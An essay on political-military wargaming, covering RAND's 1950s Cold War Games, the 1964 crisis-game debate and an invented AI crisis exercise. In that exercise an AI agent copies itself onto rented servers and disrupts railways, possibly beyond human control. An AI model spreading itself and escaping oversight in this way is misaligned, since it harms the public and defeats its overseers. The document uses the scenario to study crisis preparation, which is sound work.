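# Wargames as preparation for AI crises, and the RAND tradition of strategic games

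## What a wargame is and how one is run

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis, and those decisions affect what happens next. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and look for faults in plans, and companies, emergency services and aid organisations now run them too. In a political-military game, teams of players stand in for governments and can use diplomacy and economic pressure as well as force. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that works largely for the US government, developed games of this kind in the 1950s. Since 2025 it has also run exercises in which the crisis comes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

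No single definition of a wargame is generally accepted, and definitions differ on the role of the players. NATO's formal definition described a war game as a simulation of a military operation that uses specific rules, data, methods and procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) set that definition aside because it left out the players' decisions. It preferred a model of warfare in which events "affect, and are affected by, the decisions made by the players". The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, later produced by Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that works on modernising the alliance's forces, also treats players' decisions as essential. The handbook, which is not an official NATO publication, says a wargame needs players who make decisions, some friction that makes deciding hard (an opponent, scarce resources, missing information), and consequences to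 which the players must respond.

Older definitions also assumed two sides. Peter Perla, an American naval analyst, wrote in 1990 of players "representing the opposing sides". By 2007, according to the website OpAnalytics, he had dropped the phrase, which implied a head-to-head contest. The change matters because players in an AI crisis may not know whether they have an opponent.

### Wargames and their neighbours

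The wargame's closest relative is the tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion of an invented crisis. The organisers may fix the story in advance, so that it unfolds the same way whatever the participants decide. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), which sets out American doctrine for civil emergency exercises, lists tabletop exercises and games as separate types. Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types* summarises the doctrine, saying that a tabletop helps staff understand and assess their plans, while a game is used to explore decisions and their consequences.

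An event is a wargame if the players' decisions in the first hour can change what happens in the second. If the organisers would have shown the same slide whatever the players did, they ran a tabletop exercise, even if they called it a wargame. The distinction is not always sharp. The UK Ministry of Defence tells designers to avoid events so predetermined that they constrain the players, yet it counts pre-scripted stories among the variants of a wargame. An organiser may also fix one event, such as a second attack at noon, and leave the rest open. A fixed story suits some purposes. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its staff can follow the evacuation plan needs a scenario in which the fire reaches the wards.

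Game theory is a branch of mathematics and needs no players. Suppose two governments each hold half the evidence about a runaway AI system and must choose whether to share it. If both share, each receives a payoff of 3; if both withhold, each receives 1; if only one shares, it receives 0 and the other receives 4. Withholding gives a higher payoff whatever the other government does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two governments that care only about these payoffs both withhold and receive 1 each, although both would have received 3 by sharing. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Brewer's survey of the field for RAND, *Gaming* (1974), gives it as an example of a complex decision reduced to its barest essentials. The theorist has to supply the moves and payoffs before the analysis starts, whereas a player in a wargame can think of a move that nobody listed, such as passing the evidence through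 a third country.

A computer simulation runs a model of some system forward in time. Many wargames include one, such as a program that calculates how quickly a fleet burns fuel, but the program alone is not a wargame because its author made every decision before it ran. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a US Navy officer's thesis on strategic gaming, Mobley (1987) similarly distinguishes gaming from analysis, in which the analyst fixes the human decisions in advance.

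Scenario writing has the same limitation, since one author controls every character. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist who ran games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought games were valuable because they exposed players to the will of an opponent who starts from very different assumptions. In *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959) argued that neither thinking alone nor cooperative discussion could provide this.

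Finally, a forecaster tries to state what will happen and how likely it is. Brewer thought a game generally could not identify the single most likely outcome, with its time and size, but could reveal a range of feasible outcomes and how events might interact. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says that a game can illustrate that something is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable. A 1964 dispute at RAND concerned how much a game can show even within that limit.

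### The working parts, in an invented AI crisis

AI exercises use some specialized terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as people. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and nobody can readily stop them. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can run or alter it.

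An invented example is a game for about a dozen people that lasts one afternoon. Its scenario, meaning the background story and the state of the world when play begins, is set on a March morning two years from now. Freight trains are stopping across the eastern United States because something is rewriting their schedules. Engineers trace the changes to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and find copies of it on rented servers in three countries. The agent runs on an open-weight model from a foreign company. A foreign government or criminals may have sent it, or nobody may be directing it any longer, which is called loss of control. Establishing who or what carried out an attack is called attribution.

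Six players take roles on the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council that advises the president. Four more, in another room, play the government of the country where the company is based. Each player receives a page on their office's powers and aims. Bloomfield recommended that before play begins, teams also write down what they want and how they expect the crisis to unfold, so that everyone can later compare those expectations with what happened. The referees form the control team, which runs the scenario, passes information to the players and decides outcomes.

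A wargame is played in turns, each of which is one round of briefing, discussion and decision covering a set period in the scenario. The first turn here covers eight hours of the crisis and takes one hour to play. Halfway through, the control team gives both rooms an inject, which is news or an event introduced during play. In this one, a hospital group in Ohio has found the same agent in its network. The American team argues about whether to warn the foreign government and runs out of time. It orders the hosting companies to switch off every server on which engineers have found a copy, without calling anyone abroad.

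### The same turn under two kinds of referee

Suppose first that this is a free-form game, which has no fixed list of moves and in which referees judge what each move leads to. The control team, made up of a network engineer, a retired diplomat and a former railway official, confers for ten minutes. They rule that the companies comply within four hours and that most copies stop, but that the foreign government puts its cyber forces on alert after seeing servers on its territory go offline without any notice from Washington. The next turn therefore opens with a diplomatic crisis that the scenario's author didn't plan, caused by the players' failure to notify that government.

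Referees using free judgement can rule on any move, including an omission. Brewer considered free-form games the cheapest type and the most likely to produce new insights, but also the hardest to control technically. Their outcomes depend on who the referees are. Three other referees might have ruled that the foreign government was relieved, and the players have no way to check the ruling. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player". They can also be wrong about what is plausible. Bloomfield recalls that MIT students in 1958 anticipated the revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, and that the umpires doubted the move.

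If the turn is run as a rigid game, written rules, tables or a computer determine the results. The control team rolls a six-sided die, adds 1 if the players took more than six hours of scenario time to act, and looks up the outcome in a table.

| Order | Total of 1–2 | Total of 3–4 | Total of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the known servers | Every copy stops | Half the copies stop | The agent reaches new servers |
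| Disconnect the railway from the internet | Trains run by evening | Trains run the next day | Trains stop for three days |
| Give the foreign government the evidence | It helps | It does not reply | It publishes the evidence |

A team that acts within six hours has a two in six chance of stopping every copy of the agent and a two in six chance that the agent spreads. The American team took eight hours, so one point is added to its die roll, which lowers its chance of stopping every copy to one in six and raises the chance of spread to three in six. The die shows 3, so the total is 4 and half the copies stop.

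The players can inspect this reasoning and see how their delay affected the outcome. The organisers could also run the turn with twenty other groups under the same odds and compare what they did. But the table has no row for silence, so the foreign alert never happens and the second turn is a technical problem about the remaining copies. The odds are also the designer's guess, and printing them in a table makes them look more reliable than they are. An army can base a casualty table on firing trials and past battles, but no comparable trials exist for switching off AI agents.

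Many games mix the methods. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the referees start from the table but may overrule it. In a matrix game, players argue about whether a proposed action would succeed, and then the group or an umpire decides the result. If the afternoon had been a tabletop exercise with a fixed story, the facilitator would have announced a second day without trains regardless of the players' order, and asked what the committee ought to do about it.

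After the last turn, the players leave their roles and hold a debriefing, where the Americans learn why the other room went on alert. Bloomfield reports that participants agreed almost unanimously that this was perhaps the most valuable part of a political game, though he found it unsatisfactory to hold the session straight after play because people need time to come out of a role. Organisers may add backcasting, in which they ask the players what governments should have done before the crisis. The answer might be a playbook, a response plan written in advance that says who does what and includes details such as the foreign ministry's telephone number.

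The organisers then write an after-action report, which describes what the players did and draws conclusions from it. Its quality depends on notes taken during the game. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends at least one or two analysts for each team of players, and says they should record the reasons for each ruling as well as the result.

### Three purposes and the evidence for each

The purpose of a game determines how to judge it, but Brewer found that people rarely connected the two in practice. He used a list of six purposes that included entertainment and therapy. Most policy games are meant to teach the players, discover unforeseen problems, or test a hypothesis.

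The usual evidence that wargames teach is that players enjoyed them and felt they had learned. Weightier testimony comes from the US Naval War College, whose students fought an imaginary war with Japan many times between the world wars. In 1950 Admiral Chester Nimitz, a graduate who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college that nothing in the real war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. But this is one man's recollection, delivered to his old school. Better evidence would show that people who had played made better decisions in a later, different crisis than similar people who had not. Even that would not show that the game's picture of the world was correct, since players can learn false lessons as vividly as true ones.

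A single run of a game can be enough to discover a problem, provided that somebody then looks for the problem outside the game. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game only 22 were operating by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days. Anyone could check such a finding by counting ships. The ministry's larger claims for the game are weaker. It lists the Entente Cordiale among the results, although Britain and France signed that agreement in April 1904, before the game. It also partly credits the game for the British force being in the right place in 1914, although nine years of other planning had taken place by then.

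A hypothesis from a wargame has to be checked against real events. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used games to work out how German submarines attacked convoys at night. The games suggested that the submarines slipped in among the merchant ships rather than firing from outside the convoy. This theory proved correct, but the games could show only that it was plausible, and confirming it required knowledge of what real submarines did.

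Claims about how officials behave are harder to confirm in that way. To test whether a direct telephone line makes a foreign alert less likely in the invented crisis, organisers would have to state the hypothesis beforehand, run many teams, give the line to half of them at random and keep everything else the same, including the referees' standards. The results would describe those players in that game, and cabinet members might act differently. NATO Allied Command Transformation holds that insights from a game need testing by other means before anyone treats them as conclusions. Researchers at the Hoover Institution think games are mainly valuable for showing why players arrived at an outcome, and want analysts to look for patterns across many games.

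Organisers can also use a game to win an argument. Japan's Total War Research Institute played out a war with the United States in the summer of 1941. Bloomfield notes that these games accurately anticipated some American proposals, and that the results apparently sped up preparations for war. Brewer cites them as a case of advocacy, in which an institution used gaming to support what it already preferred. Both readings can be true, which is a reason to find out who sponsored a game before considering its results.

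### From the Prussian staff to RAND

The modern wargame began in Prussia, where an official named von Reisswitz and his officer son developed a map game with detailed rules for manoeuvre. In 1824 the chief of the general staff, General von Müffling, saw it and exclaimed, "This is not a game! This is training for war!" He introduced it to the army, and other countries copied it. Later in the century some officers found the rule books too slow and let an experienced umpire decide instead, which began the split between rigid and free games. Between the world wars, Erich von Manstein, later a field marshal, introduced politics into German games. Historians usually date his first political game to 1929, but Bloomfield dates the start of the series to the early 1930s. Officers, politicians, businessmen and arms manufacturers took part, and one game was about how to deal with Poland without provoking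 France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations.

RAND, whose name is a contraction of "research and development", began in 1945 as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, set it up with money left over from wartime research because he wanted to keep civilian scientists working on air power after the war. In 1948 RAND left Douglas and became an independent non-profit corporation, with credit from the Ford Foundation, and the new US Air Force remained its main source of income through the 1950s. Its staff soon included political scientists and sociologists as well as engineers. Nuclear weapons had made preventing a war at least as pressing as fighting one, and map games about manoeuvre were of little help with prevention. Members of RAND's social science division designed the Cold War Games of 1954–1956 to include governments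 and their politics.

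## RAND's two Cold War Games, 1954–1956

Two divisions of RAND built political-military games in the mid-1950s, and each called its own the Cold War Game. The mathematicians wanted a game that others could repeat and that might eventually predict the results of American strategies. The social scientists thought the mathematicians had left out politics, so they designed a rival game. John Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, reconstructed both games from RAND's archives. Only players in the mathematicians' game fought nuclear wars, and Emery attributes this difference to the emotions that a realistic game arouses. The archives confirm that the outcomes differed, but the games differed in so many other ways that the cause is hard to establish.

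### The mathematicians' game

Alexander Mood and Olaf Helmer developed the first game with a colleague, J. O'Connell. In a 1954 paper, Mood argued that wargaming could now solve problems previously left to expert judgment. Helmer saw a game as a substitute for an experiment, since nobody could bomb real armies and factories to find out what would happen. He reasoned that if one player followed a prescribed American strategy and the others reacted as their countries would, the outcome should show where that strategy would really lead.

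A game can do this only if the same strategy gives much the same result each time, so the designers needed fixed rules and measurable quantities. Helmer wanted political experts to help set up the model and supply figures, but not to use their intuition during play. He compared a player to an analogue computer, which takes in stimuli from its surroundings and outputs decisions. Robert Specht, another RAND mathematician, pointed out that a realistic game soon becomes too complicated to repeat, while one that is easy to repeat oversimplifies the world.

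The players jointly managed nineteen countries. Each player represented a centre of power rather than a single country, and could negotiate for control of other countries. Every country had a simple economy of five commodities, which players could trade. They could also form alliances, acquire foreign bases, deploy forces, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. They could use underground organisations to sabotage a rival's military effort, call strikes or try to overthrow a government. One game lasted two weeks. The boards were in plain view, and staff at the host laboratory complained that this turned it into "just a game" and prevented the referees from controlling what each player knew.

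A rules document from 1955 gave the losses from a hydrogen-bomb attack as percentages.

| Attack | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: nobody has hit the attacker earlier that year, and nobody hit the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2: otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Level 3: all cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

Suppose two countries each have 100 units of capital, 100 million people and 100 units of military force, and neither has been attacked yet. Country A drops a hydrogen bomb on country B. The attack meets the conditions for Level 1, so B keeps 50 units of capital, 70 million people and 70 units of military force. The rules also moved a quarter of the "effective population" into emergency service for the following year. If that phrase meant the survivors, 17.5 million people go into emergency service, which leaves B 52.5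 million for everything else.

B then retaliates in the same year. Because A has already hit B, the attack counts as Level 2, and A keeps 70 units of capital, 85 million people and 85 units of military force. The country that struck first therefore ends up much better off than its victim. A player who expected an attack had a reason to attack first, even though both sides would have been better off with no attack. Further attacks on B that year might do no more damage, since the rules applied only the largest loss. Emery does not explain when a player could make a Level 3 attack. If both sides could, striking first would give no advantage.

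In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied them both. The final round of the two-week game in 1954 began in the present, covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out. Little more is known about why the players acted as they did. RAND recorded the whole two-week game, but Emery found that RAND no longer had a machine that could play the recordings.

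Members of the social science division attacked the political model as unrealistic. Helmer replied that he had neither sought nor claimed realism in detail. The only political scientist among the players made a more awkward criticism, that the game allowed no real political action. Helmer conceded that this would be devastating if true, but pointed out that the players had spent the game making threats, paying bribes, plotting and subverting one another's governments. He came away more hopeful that a game with several players could provide the structure for a model of international politics. The game produced no definite finding about how governments would behave in the Cold War.

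### The social scientists' game

Hans Speier, a sociologist who had fled Nazi Germany, headed RAND's social science division and designed its game with Herbert Goldhamer, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt. *The Night Watchman* (Bessner, 2013), a dissertation on Speier's career, reports that he thought game theory useful but, taken alone, "nonsense". Speier had worked for several government agencies during and after the Second World War, and Goldhamer had taken part in the Korean armistice talks. Both had seen that institutions, culture and accidents could affect a decision as much as calculations of power.

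Bessner traces their method to the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who taught Speier in Germany and Goldhamer in London. In the 1920s Mannheim proposed training future politicians in seminars where they would have to respond to current events, because he thought lectures could not teach people to act in an unsettled political situation. Bessner infers the influence from the personal connection and the close resemblance between the seminars and the games. He does not cite a statement by either man that Mannheim gave them the idea.

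Each team played a government. According to Goldhamer and Speier's account of the method, *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), every player had spent time in the country they represented and was familiar with many members of its ruling groups. A team could attempt anything its government had the legal power and the means to do. It gave the referees a dated, written description of its move and stated which other governments should learn of it. The team could include its reasons and the results it expected, and the referees could demand these.

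The referees first decided whether a team's move was feasible, and the team could dispute their ruling. They then decided what the other teams would find out. They might reveal the whole move, leak part of it or plant false information. They could also restart the game from an earlier date with a different decision, so that the group could compare the two courses of events.

Alongside the government teams, some players formed a committee called "Nature", which introduced events that governments do not control, such as famines, riots, inventions and the deaths of important people. Goldhamer thought that without this committee the game would include only events that governments chose to start. A team whose policy depended on an alliance with one prime minister could suddenly lose him, as happens in reality.

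The Soviet and European teams had to do what they believed their governments would do, which the designers called "predicted strategy". The American team could follow any strategy it thought best, whatever the current administration's policy, and did not have to give much weight to domestic politics. A strategy that succeeded in the game might therefore have been impossible to get through Congress. The aim was to test a range of American policies against opponents and allies who behaved realistically.

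### Four rounds

The division played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds lasted a few days each, and the participants used them largely to work out the rules. In the summer of 1955, a dozen RAND staff members spent about half their time on a third, four-week round. Real-world news kept disrupting the early rounds, so the organisers set later ones slightly in the future, where a presidential statement could not upset the scenario.

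The fourth round lasted all of April 1956, and its players did almost nothing else. Three senior State Department officers joined them. Jeffrey Kitchen played on the American team with Goldsen and Hunt, and Edward Page joined two RAND specialists on the Soviet team. Albert Franklin, a dean at the Foreign Service Institute, the department's training school, refereed with Speier and Andrew Marshall. Three RAND analysts played Western Europe. The teams could also consult a panel of economists, physicists and other specialists, including Herman Kahn, later a well-known writer on nuclear war.

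The Soviet team chose to modernise its forces while pursuing a peaceful foreign policy of economic and cultural initiatives. This divided its opponents. The European governments did not want to spend heavily on defence until they were convinced that the weapons and tactics would make sense in the future, and the players became more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. France's unstable government exasperated the Americans. While trying to repair the alliance, the teams worked out the conditions under which the United States might offer its allies a share in nuclear weapons and the Europeans might accept. RAND's participants judged this analysis one of the game's most useful results.

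Bloomfield, whose own games at MIT followed RAND's, was struck by what the 1956 round had anticipated. The players dealt with a withdrawal of some minor Soviet units from Germany, quarrels within NATO over the use of force against Nasser's Egypt, and rapid Soviet advances in technology, all of which soon appeared in the newspapers. But he lists only successes, and a month of play by specialists must also have produced many events that never happened. Without a count of those, nobody can tell whether the players foresaw more than they would have by writing separate forecasts. Bloomfield remained uncertain about the value of games for prediction.

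### Whether realism produced restraint

No player used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. In explaining why, Emery first notes that he found no explicit argument about the morality of nuclear weapons in the records of either game. He connects this with the work of Carol Cohn, who spent time among American nuclear strategists in the 1980s and found that they spoke in abstractions and euphemisms and treated humanitarian concerns as unprofessional. If players did not discuss right and wrong, their moral judgments would have to show in their actions.

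Emery next considers self-interest, since a government that fears retaliation has a good reason not to start a nuclear war. He thinks this would have restrained both groups, but only the social scientists held back, so he attributes their restraint to realism, which only their game provided. A player who had to act as a particular government in a detailed situation felt the seriousness of the decision and could imagine its effect on other people. Emery draws on Aristotle's account of practical judgment, the capacity to see what a particular situation requires without deducing it from a rule, and on David Hume's view that moral approval depends on sympathy. He argues that the mathematicians were able to disengage their moral intuitions because they had turned the dead into percentages.

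The two games differed in their rules as well as their realism, so comparing them is not the strong test Emery calls it, even though both groups worked in the same organisation at nearly the same time. A self-interested player could have reason to choose different moves under different rules. In the worked example, a player who expects to be attacked saves 20 units of capital and 15 million people by attacking first. Even a perfectly humane player could make that choice. Players in the social scientists' game had no table showing such a gain, and a team that proposed a nuclear strike would have had to defend it to sceptical referees. However, the incentive in the table may not explain the most notorious opening, the exchange of hydrogen bombs. RAND's minutes mention that exchange in May 1954, and the table comes from a 1955 document, so the earlier players may have used other figures.

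The social scientists' rules also pushed most of the teams towards restraint. The Soviet and European players had to behave as their governments would, and those governments did not start a nuclear war in 1955 or 1956. Bloomfield similarly concluded from an MIT game about a coup in Poland that even a crisis of this kind need not lead to fighting if the teams faithfully imitate the governments concerned. He also warned that a political game can end within five minutes if the scenario leaves one side no real alternative to using its strategic forces. In the episodes that Emery describes, the Soviet team had chosen a peaceful policy, so the Americans had little occasion to consider a nuclear strike, and their restraint is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been losing a war.

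The players differed too. The social scientists recruited experts on the countries concerned. Six of the eight participants in the first round also played in the fourth, so the four rounds provide less evidence than their number suggests. The mathematicians were still trying out their game's mechanism, which may have led them to push it to its limits. Emery mentions this as a possible reason they used nuclear weapons, along with a simple lack of commitment to the game, but acknowledges that he cannot be certain.

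One case in Emery's own article counts against the idea that figures numb the people who work with them. Jim Lipp, a RAND analyst, calculated that even in the best circumstances hydrogen bombs used in Europe would kill nearly two million people. The result left him close to vomiting, and he asked to leave the project. He reacted this way to a calculation, without playing a role or managing a crisis. Emery finds some support in the later MIT games, whose players also seldom used nuclear weapons, but Reid Pauly, who studied those games, thinks deterrence, practicality and concern for reputation explain most of their reluctance.

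A fair test of Emery's argument would assign players at random to a detailed or an abstract version of the same game, and would need many more groups than RAND could have run at a month each. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, a later RAND paper, Shubik and Brewer (1971) contrasted the poor replicability of free-form games with the narrow choice of moves in rigid ones. The two Cold War Games were near opposite ends of the range from free-form to rigid, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of realism from the effect of letting players invent moves.

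### What the participants took away

Emery's evidence that the social scientists' game affected its players is stronger than the evidence that realism caused their restraint. W. Phillips Davison, a RAND colleague, wrote in 1958 that participants felt "a sense of crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom, and had criticised Western leaders as timid, became as cautious as those leaders when they had to decide. Davison added that they tended to judge real foreign policy differently after the game.

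This would be an important result for a method meant to prepare people for crises, but it was Davison's impression as an observer, and RAND had not measured the players' opinions before and after. The change he described was towards sympathy with those in office. After a later game at MIT, a graduate student who was a committed Democrat announced that for the first time in his life he sympathised with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state. It is impossible to tell from the anecdote whether he had learned how hard the job was or had become too ready to excuse poor decisions.

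Goldhamer and Speier made more careful claims in their 1959 article. They said that political games were useful for education, for testing a strategy before it was used in real events, and for finding problems that needed further research. They also thought that players gained a new understanding of the pressures, uncertainties and moral difficulties under which officials make foreign policy. But they gave part of the credit to the players, who they said would not have felt those pressures without taking their roles seriously. On this account, a realistic design was not enough.

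Their claim about testing strategies needs the most caution. When Goldhamer first proposed the game in 1954, he said it was not meant as a quick and effective way to test strategies for the Cold War. He wanted slow play with long arguments, hoping that players who had to defend intuitive decisions would state their political assumptions more clearly. The four rounds suited that purpose well, but they were too few, and depended too much on the referees' judgment, to show that one American strategy would work better than another.

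### From RAND to the government

The social scientists' game was more successful outside RAND than inside it. RAND's analysts eventually decided that it took too much time from their other work, and Speier's division remained marginal in an organisation that preferred mathematics. The mathematicians' approach led towards games played with computers, and much later RAND replaced some of the players with programs.

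Speier and his colleagues promoted their method energetically. According to Bessner, the State Department had telephoned during the first game to ask whether its analysts could take part. One of its officers was so impressed by the fourth round that by 1958 the department was looking into using political games at the Foreign Service Institute. Speier presented the method to social scientists in 1956 and 1957 and at West Point in 1959, and Goldhamer lectured on it at the Army War College. Bloomfield said there in November 1959 that the services' advanced schools were already experimenting with games that combined political and military play. A note in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* records that by the end of that year instructors had also tried political games with undergraduates at Columbia, MIT and West Point.

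MIT became the political game's most important route into the government. Davison took leave from RAND to teach there and directed a game that Bloomfield learned of. Paul Kecskemeti, who had played in RAND's rounds, then helped Bloomfield prepare the game about Poland. Senior scholars and officials played it for three days in the autumn of 1958. It had ten teams instead of RAND's three because Bloomfield expected the crisis to reach the United Nations. A second game for officials, in 1960, dealt with the Middle East. Henry Rowen, a former RAND researcher working in the Defense Department, recommended the method to the Joint War Games Agency, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had set up in the Pentagon.

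The agency used it during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when the Soviet Union was demanding that Western forces leave the city. That September the agency held two games about the crisis, the first at Camp David, the president's country retreat. Thomas Schelling, an economist who consulted for RAND, wrote the scenario and directed the play. The players included McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser; Henry Kissinger; and Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who later briefed Kennedy on the outcomes.

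## The 1964 dispute at RAND over what crisis games can show

The Berlin exercises that Schelling directed were crisis games, meaning political-military games about a short, dangerous confrontation. By 1964 people at RAND disagreed about whether such games could teach anything about a real crisis. Robert Levine, a RAND analyst who had taken part in at least one, criticised them. Schelling replied, as did William Jones, who had designed the procedures for three of RAND's games. Their drafts circulated in RAND's internal mail. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished them in 1991 because he felt the issues were still relevant.

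In *Crisis Games 27 Years Later*, Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991) disagreed about what one can infer from a game. Levine objected that a game follows only one of many possible paths, that what look like findings can be the designers' own assumptions, and that readers can mistake a vivid result for a policy conclusion. He doubted that games were much use even for producing hypotheses worth testing. Schelling and Jones thought games could do things no other method could.

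### One path among many

Levine argued that playing a scenario makes it seem more likely than it is. After two days of playing through one sequence of events, a group remembers it, while the other ways the same opening could have developed remain abstract. The American team in the invented AI game may then expect a foreign alert in any such crisis, even though the alert might not have happened if a faster chairman had left time for a telephone call.

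Schelling gave a different defence of games. He defined a game as having at least two separate decision centres, neither of which knows the other's plans or what information it has. Many exercises that organisers call games don't meet this definition, including any with a single group of players. Only people who are really separated can misread, bluff or intimidate one another, which a lone author or a team working together cannot do. On this view, a single path through a game can be enough to learn from. If the foreign team takes the American server shutdown for an attack, the organisers have learned that intelligent people can read it that way, no matter how many other groups would have read it correctly.

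In an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a man who had played in official games in the early 1960s recalled one in which American, British, French and German players tested a new procedure. Their governments would agree in advance what to do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the procedure had mainly shifted the dispute from what to do next to which stage they had reached, with the same arguments as before. One game was enough to reveal this gap in the plan, although it could not show how often the gap would matter.

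Schelling also thought a game could show how obvious something is. He compared the designer to someone who has hidden a face in a drawing. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find, because he already knows where it is, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else. Likewise, a designer who assumes that any sensible team would telephone the foreign government can't judge how obvious that move is until a team plays the game.

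### A list nobody can write

Schelling gave the argument its best-known form in a 1987 essay, *The Role of War Games and Exercises*. He conceded that ordinary analysis could in principle reach the same insights as games, as far as most of their attractions were concerned, such as their power to motivate people. He thought one quality did set games apart, and he explained it with what he called an impossibility theorem, that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

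This is close to a tautology. It justifies consulting someone else, but not necessarily through a game, since a colleague who reads a draft plan can also point out what its author missed. An economist's blog post, *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), extends the remark to economic models, since even a simple supply and demand model makes its users consider causes they might otherwise have missed. Schelling's 1964 argument about separate decision centres is a stronger case for games, because a colleague commenting on a draft has no plans of his own to conceal and no reason to misread the author's.

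The theorem also guarantees nothing about what a game will produce. Players with the same training may overlook the same possibilities. They may also surprise the designer with a move that no government would make.

### What four matching runs establish

Suppose the organisers of the AI game play its first turn with four different groups, and all four switch off the servers without warning the foreign government. This result alone would not show that almost any group would do the same. Let *p* be the share of all comparable groups that would give no warning. If the groups decide independently, the probability that all four give none is *p*⁴.

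| Share of all groups that would give no warning | Chance that four groups out of four give none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 47% | 5% |
| 30% | 1% |

If 30% of groups would have telephoned, the organisers would still see four silent groups about one time in four. Statisticians commonly reject a value only if it would make the observed result rarer than one in twenty. By that standard, four silent groups rule out the possibility that fewer than about 47% of all groups would stay silent, so slightly more than half might still have given a warning. Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. If one group in ten would do something disastrous, four runs will miss it about two times in three, and the organisers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

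RAND's social scientists played four rounds of their Cold War Game, and nobody used nuclear weapons in any of them. Even if the rounds had been independent, that record alone would be consistent with a chance of nuclear use as high as about 53% in each round.

### Assumptions that come back as findings

Levine complained that games combined "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". The scenarios departed from present events, and the players differed from the officials they stood in for. Any mistake the designers made about either could affect the result.

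Jones answered the complaint about history by arguing that international quarrels last, so an organiser could base a game on current news and add only future equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to continue into 1970, and both did. He did not think such scenarios were perfect for deciding what forces to buy, but he thought re-fighting the last war was worse. Harvey DeWeerd, who wrote scenarios for RAND, later gave the approach some support with a 1968 scenario of events in the Middle East up to 1973. Brewer found it strikingly accurate, though he does not count what it got right and wrong. The approach is less helpful for a kind of crisis that has not yet been in the news.

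Jones's three games directly test Levine's worry. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes how a Blue team, playing the United States, confronted a Red team, playing the Soviet Union, in imagined European crises set in the late 1960s. In the North Flank game, the teams planned separately over two afternoons, then revealed their plans to each other in a seminar. Seeing each other's plans unrealistically affected what they planned next. In the Central Front game, they kept their plans secret and met on five successive mornings, but objected to being held to plans that a real government would have kept revising. The South Flank game lasted two weeks, and the teams met on alternate mornings so that each could respond to the other. Blue had separate political and military sections in this game.

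Averch and Lavin thought that violence might rise much more slowly in a real crisis than in the games, although they were unsure whether it would stop at a lower level. They blamed the games' rapid escalation partly on the rules. The teams could exchange only formal notes and hot-line messages, which the referees screened. Ambassadors could not sound out their counterparts, and teams could not make offers through agents they could later disown. A note alone tended to look weak, so the teams paired notes with military moves.

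Doctrine about escalation made matters worse. Blue's players argued about whether to escalate in the smallest possible steps, which would test Red's intentions at little risk, or in jumps that Red could not predict. They settled on small steps at first and jumps later. Red answered each move in kind, so Blue decided small steps were useless and went straight to large ones. Averch and Lavin found this tit-for-tat more common in their games than in history. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance, a Soviet reply in kind might have included pressure on Berlin. They knew of no real crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as long as Red did, but they did not rule out a future one.

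The referees also affected the course of events. *Crisis Games and RAND* suggests that Cold War crises suited gaming because the two superpowers mattered far more than other states, whose actions the referees could invent. Inventing them caused trouble in the South Flank game. One country played by the referees left a note from Blue unanswered, while Red learned that the same country was wavering. Blue acted on what it took the silence to mean, and Red told the referees that it was willing to accept Blue's terms. The crisis was about to end, so the referees changed the country's behaviour to prolong the game.

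The military findings illustrate Levine's objection even better. Averch and Lavin reported that all three games showed how much political leaders needed to be able to reinforce a region quickly. But all three put the United States at a clear military disadvantage, which would lead players to want reinforcements. The agreement among the games adds little because they shared this assumption. Averch and Lavin's later paper, *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises* (1965), raises a similar problem. It reports that political leaders in hand-played games often failed to adapt their policies to the limits of military command. That may well be true of governments, but the designers of the South Flank game had put Blue's politicians and soldiers in separate sections and restricted communication between them.

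Averch and Lavin acknowledged all of this. They said that crisis games were poor predictors and that conclusions about crises drawn from games alone were doubtful, but they valued games for producing questions that other methods could test. They also pointed out, fairly, that haste and a narrow focus are common in real crises too. An artificial rule may therefore produce realistic behaviour, but no one can tell from the game alone when it has.

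### Analysts, officials and the public

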